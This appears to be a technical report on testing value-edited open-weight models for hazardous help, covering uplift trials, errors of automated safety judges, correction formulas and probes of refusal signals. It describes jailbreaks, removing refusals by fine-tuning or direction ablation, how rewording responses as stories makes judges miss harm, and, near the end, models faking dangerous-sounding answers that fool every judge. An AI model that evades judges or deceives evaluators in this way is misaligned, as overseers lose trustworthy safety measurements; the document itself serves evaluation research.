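A value edit makes the worst case worse only if it makes the model more capable of harm than the original, which few value edits are likely to do. Almost every value edit, even one that removed every hazard refusal, would therefore pass a test that measured only the worst case.

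Capability still matters because it determines how much harm a loss of refusals could do. If an edit halves the refusals of Llama 3.2 1B, whose chemistry score is no better than chance, the added danger is very small. The same loss is much more serious in a model that writes better answers than experts do.

A small publisher can check this without repeating OpenAI's work by giving both released models the same multiple-choice hazard questions, as Bowen and colleagues did, along with some harmless open-ended ones. It then does not need to create a helpful-only version, which would be dangerous if it leaked. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that risk and recommend strict limits on access, and OpenAI did not release the models it had trained for the gpt-oss study. However, this test could miss knowledge that appears only in long answers about hazardous subjects. An expert institution could test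 for that once on a helpful-only version of the original model, and every later editor could use the result.

### From test questions to a laboratory

A common objection to capability tests is that answering questions about biology is different from doing biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 had internet access, and the other 77 had both internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

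The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% (p = 0.059). A larger share of them also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

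So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. With the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because models and novices' skill in using them will improve. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off during the trial, but this differs from testing helpful-only models because it doesn't remove refusals from a model's weights.

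Models helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with models and some with only the internet. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, though that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so a model's benchmark score can overstate what an inexperienced person will achieve with it.

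Experts can also rate a model's instructions highly when the instructions add little to a web search. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 novices write attack plans for a controlled study at Amazon, with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which novices had used the model, and nobody carried the plans out. They rated the model's instruction expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but the researchers found a material advantage over the internet only for radiological plans. Amazon then added safeguards, including further training and a content moderation system, and the advantage fell below the threshold when it repeated the test. The second result would not apply to someone running the weights alone, because they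 would not have the moderation system.

Lack of hands-on skill is one explanation for the weak laboratory results. Participants in both groups of Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Their summary chart shows advice becoming more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial will be a poor guide to how much newer models help. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

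The objection is right that high scores don't prove a model would help anyone build a weapon. Low scores are more informative if the testers have tried hard to bring out what the model knows, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. Tests on a computer are the only practical way to compare an edited model with its original. A trial like Hong's takes months and could miss a doubling of the odds, and the difference between two versions of the same model will often be smaller than that.

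### People who never change the weights

Capability tests can't replace refusal tests, because most people use a model without removing its refusals. Edit A in the invented example is as capable as the original, so a capability test would show no difference. But someone who types in hazardous requests would get useful help from Edit A four times as often as from the original.

This matters most when a company hosts the model. Perplexity served R1 1776 to its own customers, who had no access to the weights and could get around a refusal only with a jailbreak. If the model had refused fewer hazardous requests, there would have been less protection against misuse by these customers, regardless of what a skilled attacker could do with the downloadable copy. A service that lets customers fine-tune the model gives some of them another way to remove its refusals.

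In downloaded models, refusals give less protection than the difficulty of retraining suggests, because once one person has removed a popular model's refusals and published the result, everyone else needs only to find it. Refusals on hosted models may not stop many people either. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. However, some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and test questions can look much more innocent than a request for help with an attack.

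A publisher that hosts an edited model and also releases its weights needs two sets of refusal results, one from the service as customers use it, with its filters on, and one from the weights alone. The capability results apply to both, but they matter more for the weights because the publisher can't correct a downloaded copy.

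## Whether automated judges can detect a change in hazardous help

Automated judges read most of the thousands of responses that testing produces. A comparison of the model before and after customization is reliable only if the judges make the same errors on both versions. Recent studies have found large errors, with judges both overestimating and underestimating harm, and the wording of a response affects how often these errors occur.

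### Errors that overall agreement can hide

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless response that the judge flags as harmful help, and a false negative is harmful help that the judge passes. Two rates describe how often it avoids these mistakes:

sensitivity = harmful answers flagged / all harmful answers

specificity = harmless responses passed / all harmless responses.

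Suppose a model gives harmful help in 1% of 10,000 responses, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful help (100)** | 80 | 20 |
| **Harmless (9,900)** | 297 | 9,603 |

This judge classifies 96.8% of the responses correctly, but a judge that passed every response would be correct 99% of the time. Only 80 of the 377 responses this judge flags are harmful, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 21%. It flags 3.8% of the responses as harmful, almost four times the true rate of 1%.

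Checks of whether a judge agrees with itself have the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model judges the same responses in six languages. On subjects such as financial advice, the safety verdicts from Cohere's Command A matched 98.7% of the time. But it gave nearly every response the same verdict, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. It scored 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

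### Judges that report too much harm

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that safety judges do little better than chance under adversarial testing. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and with four kinds of jailbreak. People then labelled 6,642 responses from 1 (plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful and compared these labels with the verdicts of four published judges.

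The paper's main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. Many results were close to that. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the judge, the model and the attack. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

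A poorly chosen cut-off doesn't explain these results. JailJudge, another of the four, scored a harmful response from Llama higher than a harmless one 48% of the time with one jailbreak and 64% with another, where 50% is chance. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

The errors that Schwinn and colleagues emphasise inflate attack success. One jailbreak tries each request up to 10,000 times and selects the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful, so its recorded successes include the judge's false positives along with any real failures. In one comparison, it ranked as the strongest attack, but it ranked as the weakest after the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision.

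However, people labelled only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This saved a lot of labelling, since most responses to jailbreaks are refusals or irrelevant, but it also removed most of the easy cases. If a judge classifies 800 plain refusals and 200 hard cases, and gets every refusal and half of the hard cases right, it is 90% accurate overall but 50% accurate on the hard cases. "Near chance" may therefore describe the judge's accuracy on hard cases but not on everything a model writes.

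The selection also meant that nobody looked for harmful answers that StrongREJECT had missed, so the study could show that StrongREJECT overcounted successful attacks but not that it undercounted them. The paper prints counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but with the percentages swapped. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that labels for greater harm were rarer. If so, only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct.

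The labels scored compliance and ignored accuracy, so a response containing malicious code that would never run still counted as harmful. This is a reasonable way to measure willingness, but testing for catastrophic assistance would require stricter labels, and under those even more of the flags would probably have been false positives.

Three other studies tested the HarmBench classifier against human labels and found much higher accuracy: *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), and *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025).

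| Study | Responses with human labels | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from the classifier's own validation set | 90% |
| Mu | 400 responses to jailbreaks, including refusals | 88% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 responses, half of them harmful | 83% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Direct requests; only responses that StrongREJECT flagged | As low as 45% (Llama), up to 58% (Gemma) |

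Judges can do better than guessing on hard cases, though. Mu also tested six judging methods on the 330 responses without refusal phrases from the JailMeter study. The best, JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions, judged 95% of them correctly. StrongREJECT judged 93% correctly, although it had missed about three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks in JailMeter's own test. Both tests used the same responses, so the results probably differ because Mu used a different language model to apply StrongREJECT's instructions, and perhaps a different threshold. A tester therefore has to check the exact combination of instructions, model and threshold, because a method that did well in another study may not do as well with a different combination.

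### Judges that report too little

In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), some judges made the opposite error and missed nearly all the harmful answers. Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine kinds of jailbreak and collected 900 responses from each of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Eight language models, all given the same instructions, then labelled every response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. For Qwen's responses, the share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b. The counts for Gemma's 900 responses follow.

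| Judge | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of the 900 responses as compliance, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference judge, on 78.0% of them. That agreement rate alone is weak evidence that Llama could be a cheap substitute for Gemini. Gemini labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a judge that labelled every response a refusal would have agreed with it nearly as often.

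The counts by class show the problem immediately and require no extra judging. A count of zero might only mean that the model never complied, but it is suspicious when other competent judges often use the label for the same responses. Bin Safi's rule flags any judge that uses the label at most a third as often as the judge with the second-highest count. Using the second-highest count prevents one judge that overuses the label from setting the threshold. The rule excludes judges that agree with the reference no more than a judge repeating its most common label would. In the table, the second-highest compliance count is 164, and a third of that is about 55, so the rule flags Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, but not Llama 3.3 70B.

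The three flagged judges mostly labelled compliance as evasion. Of the 128 responses that Gemini labelled as compliant, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal. The judges' instructions described evasion as deflecting into forms such as fiction, educational overviews or disclaimers without giving harmful detail, and several of the jailbreaks produce harmful answers in those forms. Bin Safi suggests that the small judges responded to the form and overlooked the detail, but didn't test this by changing the instructions. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between judges, since gpt-oss-20b reported slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

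The higher counts may still be wrong, because the reference is another automated judge. Bin Safi therefore asked volunteers who didn't know the study's hypotheses to label a sample of the responses. Weighted to represent all 900 responses, their labels implied compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma. Gemini's labels for the same samples implied 16.5% and 14.9%, so even the reference's counts were probably too low. The human figures are rough, because the weighting reduced the effective sample sizes to 59 and 33 responses.

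The counting rule is less useful for a model that rarely complies. It applies only when another judge assigns a class to at least 10% of the responses. Bin Safi found that it gave no result for a fourth set, in which no judge reported more than 8.6% compliance. A value-customized model that refuses most hazardous requests would usually fall below the 10% threshold too. A tester could mix in answers that people have confirmed to be harmful and see how many the judge finds.

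### Opposite errors on the same responses

The two studies can both be right because they tested different kinds of judge on different selections of responses. Schwinn and colleagues used judges built for safety work and looked at flagged responses, where false positives are easy to find. Bin Safi used general-purpose language models and looked at every response, which could also reveal compliance that the judges missed.

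Gao compared both kinds of judge on the same set of responses, using the majority vote of three people as the standard. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's figures. People considered about 45% of the responses harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
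| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The classifier overreported harm and the general-purpose models underreported it, by a very wide margin in two cases. Gao did not tune the instructions for those models, which may explain some of their misses, and all three are small.

These results also show why multiplying by precision, as Schwinn and colleagues did and as Gao recommends for the classifier, is only half a correction. It removes false positives but doesn't restore the harmful answers that the judge missed. The full version is

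true rate = reported rate × precision / sensitivity.

This correction lowers the reported rate by about 14% for the HarmBench classifier. For Qwen2.5 7B, correcting for precision alone would lower the rate by 6%, but the full correction multiplies it by 5.4. Gao says a precision correction does not fix the language-model judges.

Many security teams never check which judge their software uses. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses. They kept the attacks and responses the same but replaced Garak's default judges, mostly simple text-matching rules, with the language model Grok 4.1. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

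A third model, GPT-5.2, served as the standard. It agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200 responses. By that standard, the default judges were right 72% of the time in the disputed categories, and Grok was right 89% of the time. For requests to write malware, the defaults were right only 20.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for Grok. But the defaults did better in four categories, so replacing every rule with a language model would have made some results worse.

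### Why a value edit is a hard case

A value edit can change a judge's errors by changing how the model writes. An edited model might stop apologising and answer bluntly, or it might add historical context or a balanced list of viewpoints to everything it writes. Such style changes affect judges' verdicts even when the hazardous content stays the same.

To isolate the effect of style, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half harmful and half harmless, as bullet points, formal news or stories. People gave the rewritten responses almost exactly the same labels as the originals. But when the responses were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. Google's ShieldGemma classifier missed 70%, up from 50%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%.

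Llama Guard 3, by contrast, missed slightly fewer harmful stories, but its false positives rose from 12% to 18%. A tester therefore can't assume that a change in tone will affect every judge in the same way. With only 50 harmful responses, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

A shift of the size measured for the HarmBench classifier could reverse the result of a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the original model gives harmful help on 10% of requests in its ordinary style, and the edited model gives it on 20% in a storytelling style. In the ordinary style the classifier flagged 88% of harmful responses and 22% of harmless ones, and in the storytelling style 64% and 14%. It would report

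original: 0.88 × 10% + 0.22 × 90% = 28.6%

edited: 0.64 × 20% + 0.14 × 80% = 24.0%.

Harmful help has doubled, but the published comparison would show an improvement.

Apologies and disclaimers have a similar effect. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which of two responses was safer. When comparing a response with a copy that had an apology added at the start, most judges preferred the copy, in one case by nearly 100 percentage points, although the correct answer was always a tie. In a more realistic test, with responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Even that could be larger than the effect of a value edit. One judge, Command R, penalised the apologies.

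Gao found a similar result when judges assessed one response at a time. Adding a refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the correct verdicts from the three general-purpose models, but only 0.4% of those from the HarmBench classifier. If an edit removes a model's habit of apologising before giving a partial answer, the general-purpose judges may report more harmful help even though the answers are the same.

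The judge may also have trouble applying the editor's standard. An editor who removes censorship wants the judge to treat a frank account of a massacre as harmless and instructions for a weapon as harmful. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that the judges were unlikely to change their evaluations when given a safety definition that differed from their own prior notion of safety. A judge that normally treats frank political answers as unsafe may therefore keep flagging them despite new instructions, and so overstate the harm from the edited model, which gives those answers. Keeping political and hazardous requests in separate sets reduces this problem, except for requests that are both.

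Researchers disagree about how much a judge's errors depend on the model that wrote the responses. Erez and colleagues found that the uncertainty caused by the judge was similar across three quite different models and depended mainly on the type of attack. If that holds for value edits, the errors would largely cancel when the original and edited models are compared. However, their measure combines false positives and false negatives, so two models can have the same total error and still receive very different reported rates. Schwinn and colleagues did find differences between models, and the effect of those differences depended on the attack.

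Bin Safi also cites *Your judge is a confound*, a 2026 workshop paper by Tamsal and Rusert on fine-tuned models. According to Bin Safi, its main finding is that the choice of judge inflated the measured change in safety by about a factor of three. Microsoft used one classifier to measure the reduction of at least half that it reported for MAI-DS-R1, so that reduction may also partly reflect a change in the classifier's errors.

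### The arithmetic when harmful help is rare

Small differences in specificity matter most when a model gives harmful help only rarely. The earlier formula for refusals, rewritten for harmful help, is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose both models give harmful help 1% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 80% for both. The judge's specificity is 97% for the original model, as in the first example, but 94% for the edited model, whose blunter style causes more false positives.

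original: 0.80 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.8%

edited: 0.80 × 1% + 0.06 × 99% = 6.7%.

The edit appears to have raised harmful help by more than three-quarters, although the amount of hazardous help has not changed. With 10,000 responses from each model, this difference would be highly significant on a standard test. More responses would make the wrong conclusion look more certain, because the difference comes from the judge's errors rather than chance.

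Sensitivity has much less effect than specificity when harmful answers are this rare. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the original model's observed rate would drop by only 0.1 percentage points. A one-point change in specificity would shift the observed rate by about one point, which is as much as the true rate.

A change in the judge's specificity can also hide a real increase in harmful help. If the edit raised harmful help from 1% to 4% and made the model's tone cautious enough to raise specificity to 99.5%, the observed rate would be 3.7%, almost the same as before.

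### Correcting the observed rate

If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula can be reversed:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the authors of a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the observed rate in the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval. In the example, using the unrounded observed rates of 3.77% and 6.74%, it gives

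original: (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 1.0%

edited: (0.0674 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.94 − 1) = 1.0%.

The false difference disappears only because each calculation uses the judge's specificity for that model. Testers could instead measure the judge's errors once, on the original model, and use them for every edited version, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this requires a "judge-invariance assumption", meaning that the judge makes the same errors whichever model it assesses. Using the original model's 97% specificity for the edited model would give a corrected rate of 4.9%. The correction would then enlarge the false difference, from an apparent rise of about three-quarters to an apparent fivefold increase.

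The same paper warns that the formula becomes unstable when the judge is weak. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For a judge with 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity, it is 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. If judges are near chance on responses to jailbreaks, as Schwinn and colleagues found, no formula can reliably recover the true rate from their verdicts.

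When harmful responses are rare, it is hard to correct precisely for even a good judge's errors. Suppose a tester estimates a judge's specificity at 97% from 500 harmless responses. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 95.5% to 98.5%. If the judge flags 3.8% of a model's responses as harmful, those limits give corrected rates of −1% and 2.9%. The negative value is impossible, and the range is too wide to tell whether an edit has doubled the rate. Measuring specificity to within 0.3 percentage points would take about 12,400 labelled harmless responses from each model.

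Checking whether the judge treats the two models differently takes much less work. With about 750 labelled harmless responses from each model, a tester would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 97% to 94%. Most of those responses would be plain refusals, which a person without weapons expertise can label in seconds. If the rates differ, the uncorrected comparison is unreliable.

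### Human labels from both models

The most direct solution is to have people label responses from both models and use the judge mainly to decide which ones they read. The tester takes a random sample of the responses that the judge flagged and another of those it passed, separately for each model. The true rate is then

share flagged × harmful share of the flagged sample + share passed × harmful share of the passed sample.

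This doesn't require the judge to make the same errors on both models, because the labels measure its errors on each one. A poor judge only makes the work less efficient. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers prediction-powered inference, which uses labels in a related way. It takes the harmful share in a human-labelled sample and adds the difference between the judge's harmful rate on all the responses and its rate on that sample.

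The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote a response or what the judge decided. The tester should shuffle the two models' responses together and remove names and identifying templates, although a labeller may still recognise a model by its style. Wording also influences people. When two people checked 80 of the responses on which Gao had reversed the judges' verdicts, an added refusal sentence misled one of them twice. In Bin Safi's study, volunteers chose from six labels, and two volunteers labelling the same response agreed 85% of the time for one model and 79% for the other. At least two people should therefore label each difficult response, and people with relevant expertise should decide whether a response that doesn't refuse would actually help.

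Labelling only the flagged responses, as Schwinn and colleagues did, saves money, but it would be a serious mistake in a comparison because the judge may miss more harmful answers from one model than from the other. Suppose the original model gives harmful help in 1% of responses and the judge catches 80% of it, while the edited model gives harmful help in 2% and its new style lets the judge catch only 40%. In both cases, the harmful answers that the judge flags make up 0.8% of all responses. Even perfect human labels on the flagged responses would then show no difference, although the edit had doubled the rate of harmful help.

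The judge passed the extra harmful answers. If its specificity is 97% for both models, a random sample of 1,000 passed responses would contain about 2 harmful answers from the original and about 12 from the edited model.

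## Whether a restored refusal reflects the model's underlying willingness

Even an accurate judge can assess only what a model has written. Suppose an editor mixes safety examples into a value edit, as Microsoft did with MAI-DS-R1, and the edited model refuses hazardous requests as often as the original. Some people would still doubt that it is as safe as before. They worry that the safety examples restored the wording of refusals while the political examples left the model more inclined to help, and that it will therefore give dangerous answers once conditions change.

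Testing whether a model that refuses is still willing to help requires a measurable definition of "underlying willingness". It could mean that the model refuses requests resembling its safety examples but helps with unfamiliar ones. It could mean that the model's activations no longer distinguish hazardous requests from harmless ones, so its refusals depend on surface features such as particular words. Or it could mean that a little more training, even on harmless text, would make the model comply again. A model can be willing by one of these definitions and not by another. For example, it might refuse every unfamiliar request a tester can think of and still start helping after a few minutes of further training.

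### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces activations at each one. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at two tokens, the last one in the user's request and the last template marker after it, just before the reply begins. At both points the model has processed the whole request. They used two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

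Their measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, a and b, and ignores their sizes:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows that represent the lists. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

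At each point in the sequence, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. They could then score any new request with activations h:

score = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average).

Most requests can't show whether this score tracks harm or refusal, because models usually refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. The two can be told apart when the model makes a mistake, as when Llama 3 refused a question about how to "strangle" financial options. At the end of the request, the score tracked harm. Wrongly refused questions scored like harmless requests, and harmful requests that the model answered scored like other harmful ones. At the end of the template, the score instead tracked whether the model went on to refuse.

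Zhao and colleagues then used steering to test whether the two signals have different effects. Pushing harmless requests along the harm direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and pushing along the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The researchers then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing harmless requests along the harm direction changed the reply from the correct "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This difference suggests that the two directions encode different things.

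Part of the contrast in this experiment may come from where the researchers applied each direction. The refusal direction had almost no effect unless they applied it to the whole input, including the added question and the template markers, but they applied the harm direction only to the text before the question. The pattern in the models' mistakes doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

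The most useful result for value edits came from fine-tuning the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful requests they had not seen, but the harm signal for those requests hardly changed. A strong harm signal is therefore no evidence that a model will refuse, and a tester who checked only that signal could pass a model that answers harmful requests.

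The signal is more informative when a tester compares it, along with the refusal rate, between the original and edited models.

| Harm signal on weapons requests | Refusals of weapons requests | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Fewer | The model still distinguishes these requests but no longer refuses them |
| Weaker | Fewer | The edit changed how the model represents harm |
| Unchanged | Restored | The safety examples probably reconnected refusal to a signal that had survived |
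| Weaker | Restored | The refusals may depend on wording that the safety examples had in common |

If the model's refusals were restored but its harm signal was weaker, that result would best fit the worry that the model is still willing to help underneath. It would also be a good reason to test requests with unfamiliar wording before trying anything else.

The reference requests have to match the subject, though. A detector based on the harm signal and built from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests caught only about a third of the unsafe messages in a set of real conversations when it used Llama 3 or Qwen2. On another set, adding 50 relevant examples raised the Qwen2 detector's detection rate for sexual content from 21.5% to 94.1%. A weak signal for pathogens may therefore come from building the detector with requests about fraud and hate speech, rather than from the edit. Zhao and colleagues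 also caution that their findings may not hold for larger models.

### Probes and their controls

Many studies of internal signals rely on probes, but a probe's high accuracy is not strong evidence by itself that a model represents a concept. Frank trained probes on the activations of nine open-weight models from five developers to separate 24 politically sensitive questions about China from 24 matched questions on other subjects. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer tested. But in Qwen3-8B, probes that separated food from technology were also 100% accurate, and probes trained on the political questions with randomly shuffled labels were 100% accurate from the third layer onward.

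A straight line can split three points on a page into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. Similarly, a flat boundary can normally split 48 points into any two groups if the space has at least 47 dimensions. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so perfect accuracy on the training questions would be expected even if the labels were meaningless.

Testing the probe on questions left out of its training removes this problem. Accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, the chance level, while accuracy with the true labels ranged from 73% to 100% across eight models. In a stricter test, Frank trained the probe on five political topics and tested it on a sixth, such as Tibet. Accuracy at each model's best layer was between 93.8% and 100%. However, picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the accuracy of some models. GLM-4 scored 94.8% at its best layer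 but averaged 78.8% over a band of layers fixed in advance. Some topics also had only two test questions.

Even a probe that passes these tests doesn't show what a model will do. Probes found political sensitivity in Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, but the model refused none of the political questions in English and few in Chinese. A probe for hazardous requests has the same limitation, so its accuracy can't replace a measured refusal rate.

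To test whether the political signal affects behaviour, Frank removed its direction from the activations of four models. Frank reports that this eliminated censorship and produced accurate answers in all but Qwen3-8B. In the human-coded results for the other three, however, the number of accurate answers out of 32 rose only from 15 to 17, and the number of evasive answers fell only from 6 to 4. The result also depends on which questions define the direction. In Qwen3-8B, removing a direction based on Tiananmen questions eliminated refusals, but removing one based on eight topics lowered them only from 23.6% to about 18%.

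Frank concludes that removing a model's political direction does not disrupt its safety behaviour when that direction is nearly perpendicular to the safety direction, as it was in four of the five models measured. But Frank asked only political questions after the removal, so the claim that the models still refuse hazardous requests is an inference from the angle between the two directions.

That inference is weak. Two directions chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so almost any two unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular. A near-perpendicular angle also doesn't rule out a connection at a later stage of processing. Frank reports one possible case, in which removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also removed political censorship, although the two directions had a cosine of only about 0.05. This case is uncertain because another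 table in the paper still lists 35% of that model's answers as refusals after the removal. The steering experiments by García-Ferrero and colleagues are better evidence because they included harmful requests, many of which two small Qwen models answered.

A model can refuse less often without becoming more willing to help. The Qwen3.5 models stopped refusing Frank's Chinese questions but slanted their answers. Party-line framing had already averaged 4.33 out of 5 in the older Qwen2.5-7B, which refused only 6.2% of the questions, and 4.83 in Qwen3-8B. The exact scores are doubtful because they come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to label answers as politically evasive when people don't. In a separate set of 96 answers, it marked 43 as evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of those. Still, the newest models were plainly withholding information without refusing, and a model could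 do something similar with a weapons request.

### Answers that only sound harmful

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) studies models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate errors. In one example, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, explained how to synthesise two chemicals that do not exist.

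The researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply. Many preferred pretending over refusing, though GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The preference varied unpredictably within model families. For instance, Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often chose to pretend, but Grok 3 did not. Neither a model's reasoning mode nor its stage of post-training made a significant difference.

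In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed the models to write fake answers, which fooled all eight judges, including the HarmBench classifier and a version of StrongREJECT that used GPT-5 mini. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. Together, the experiments show that many models will fake an answer when offered the option and can do it well when told to. They don't show how often models do this unprompted in an ordinary safety test, although the paper cites scattered reports of it from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

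If a model does give fake answers, a value edit could make it more dangerous without changing its refusal rate or its attack success rate. Suppose the original model refuses 80% of hazardous requests and gives fake answers to the rest. An editor then trains it to answer political questions frankly, and the frankness spreads to hazardous requests. The edited model still refuses 80%, and a judge still counts the other 20% as harmful, but those answers are now real. Conversely, if an edit turned refusals into fake answers, the attack success rate would rise even though the model still withheld everything useful.

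Probes can help here. Panfilov and colleagues trained probes on honest and dishonest statements of simple facts, then checked them with the reworded mathematics problems that Nikolić and colleagues had designed to trigger refusals. A wrong answer to a problem that the model could solve in harmless wording was good evidence of deliberate error. The researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

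F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The score was 96% for QwQ-32B and 73% for Qwen3-32B, but only 8% for Qwen3-4B. When the researchers told three 32-billion-parameter models to fake harmful answers, the probes flagged more than 99% of those answers, but they flagged fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

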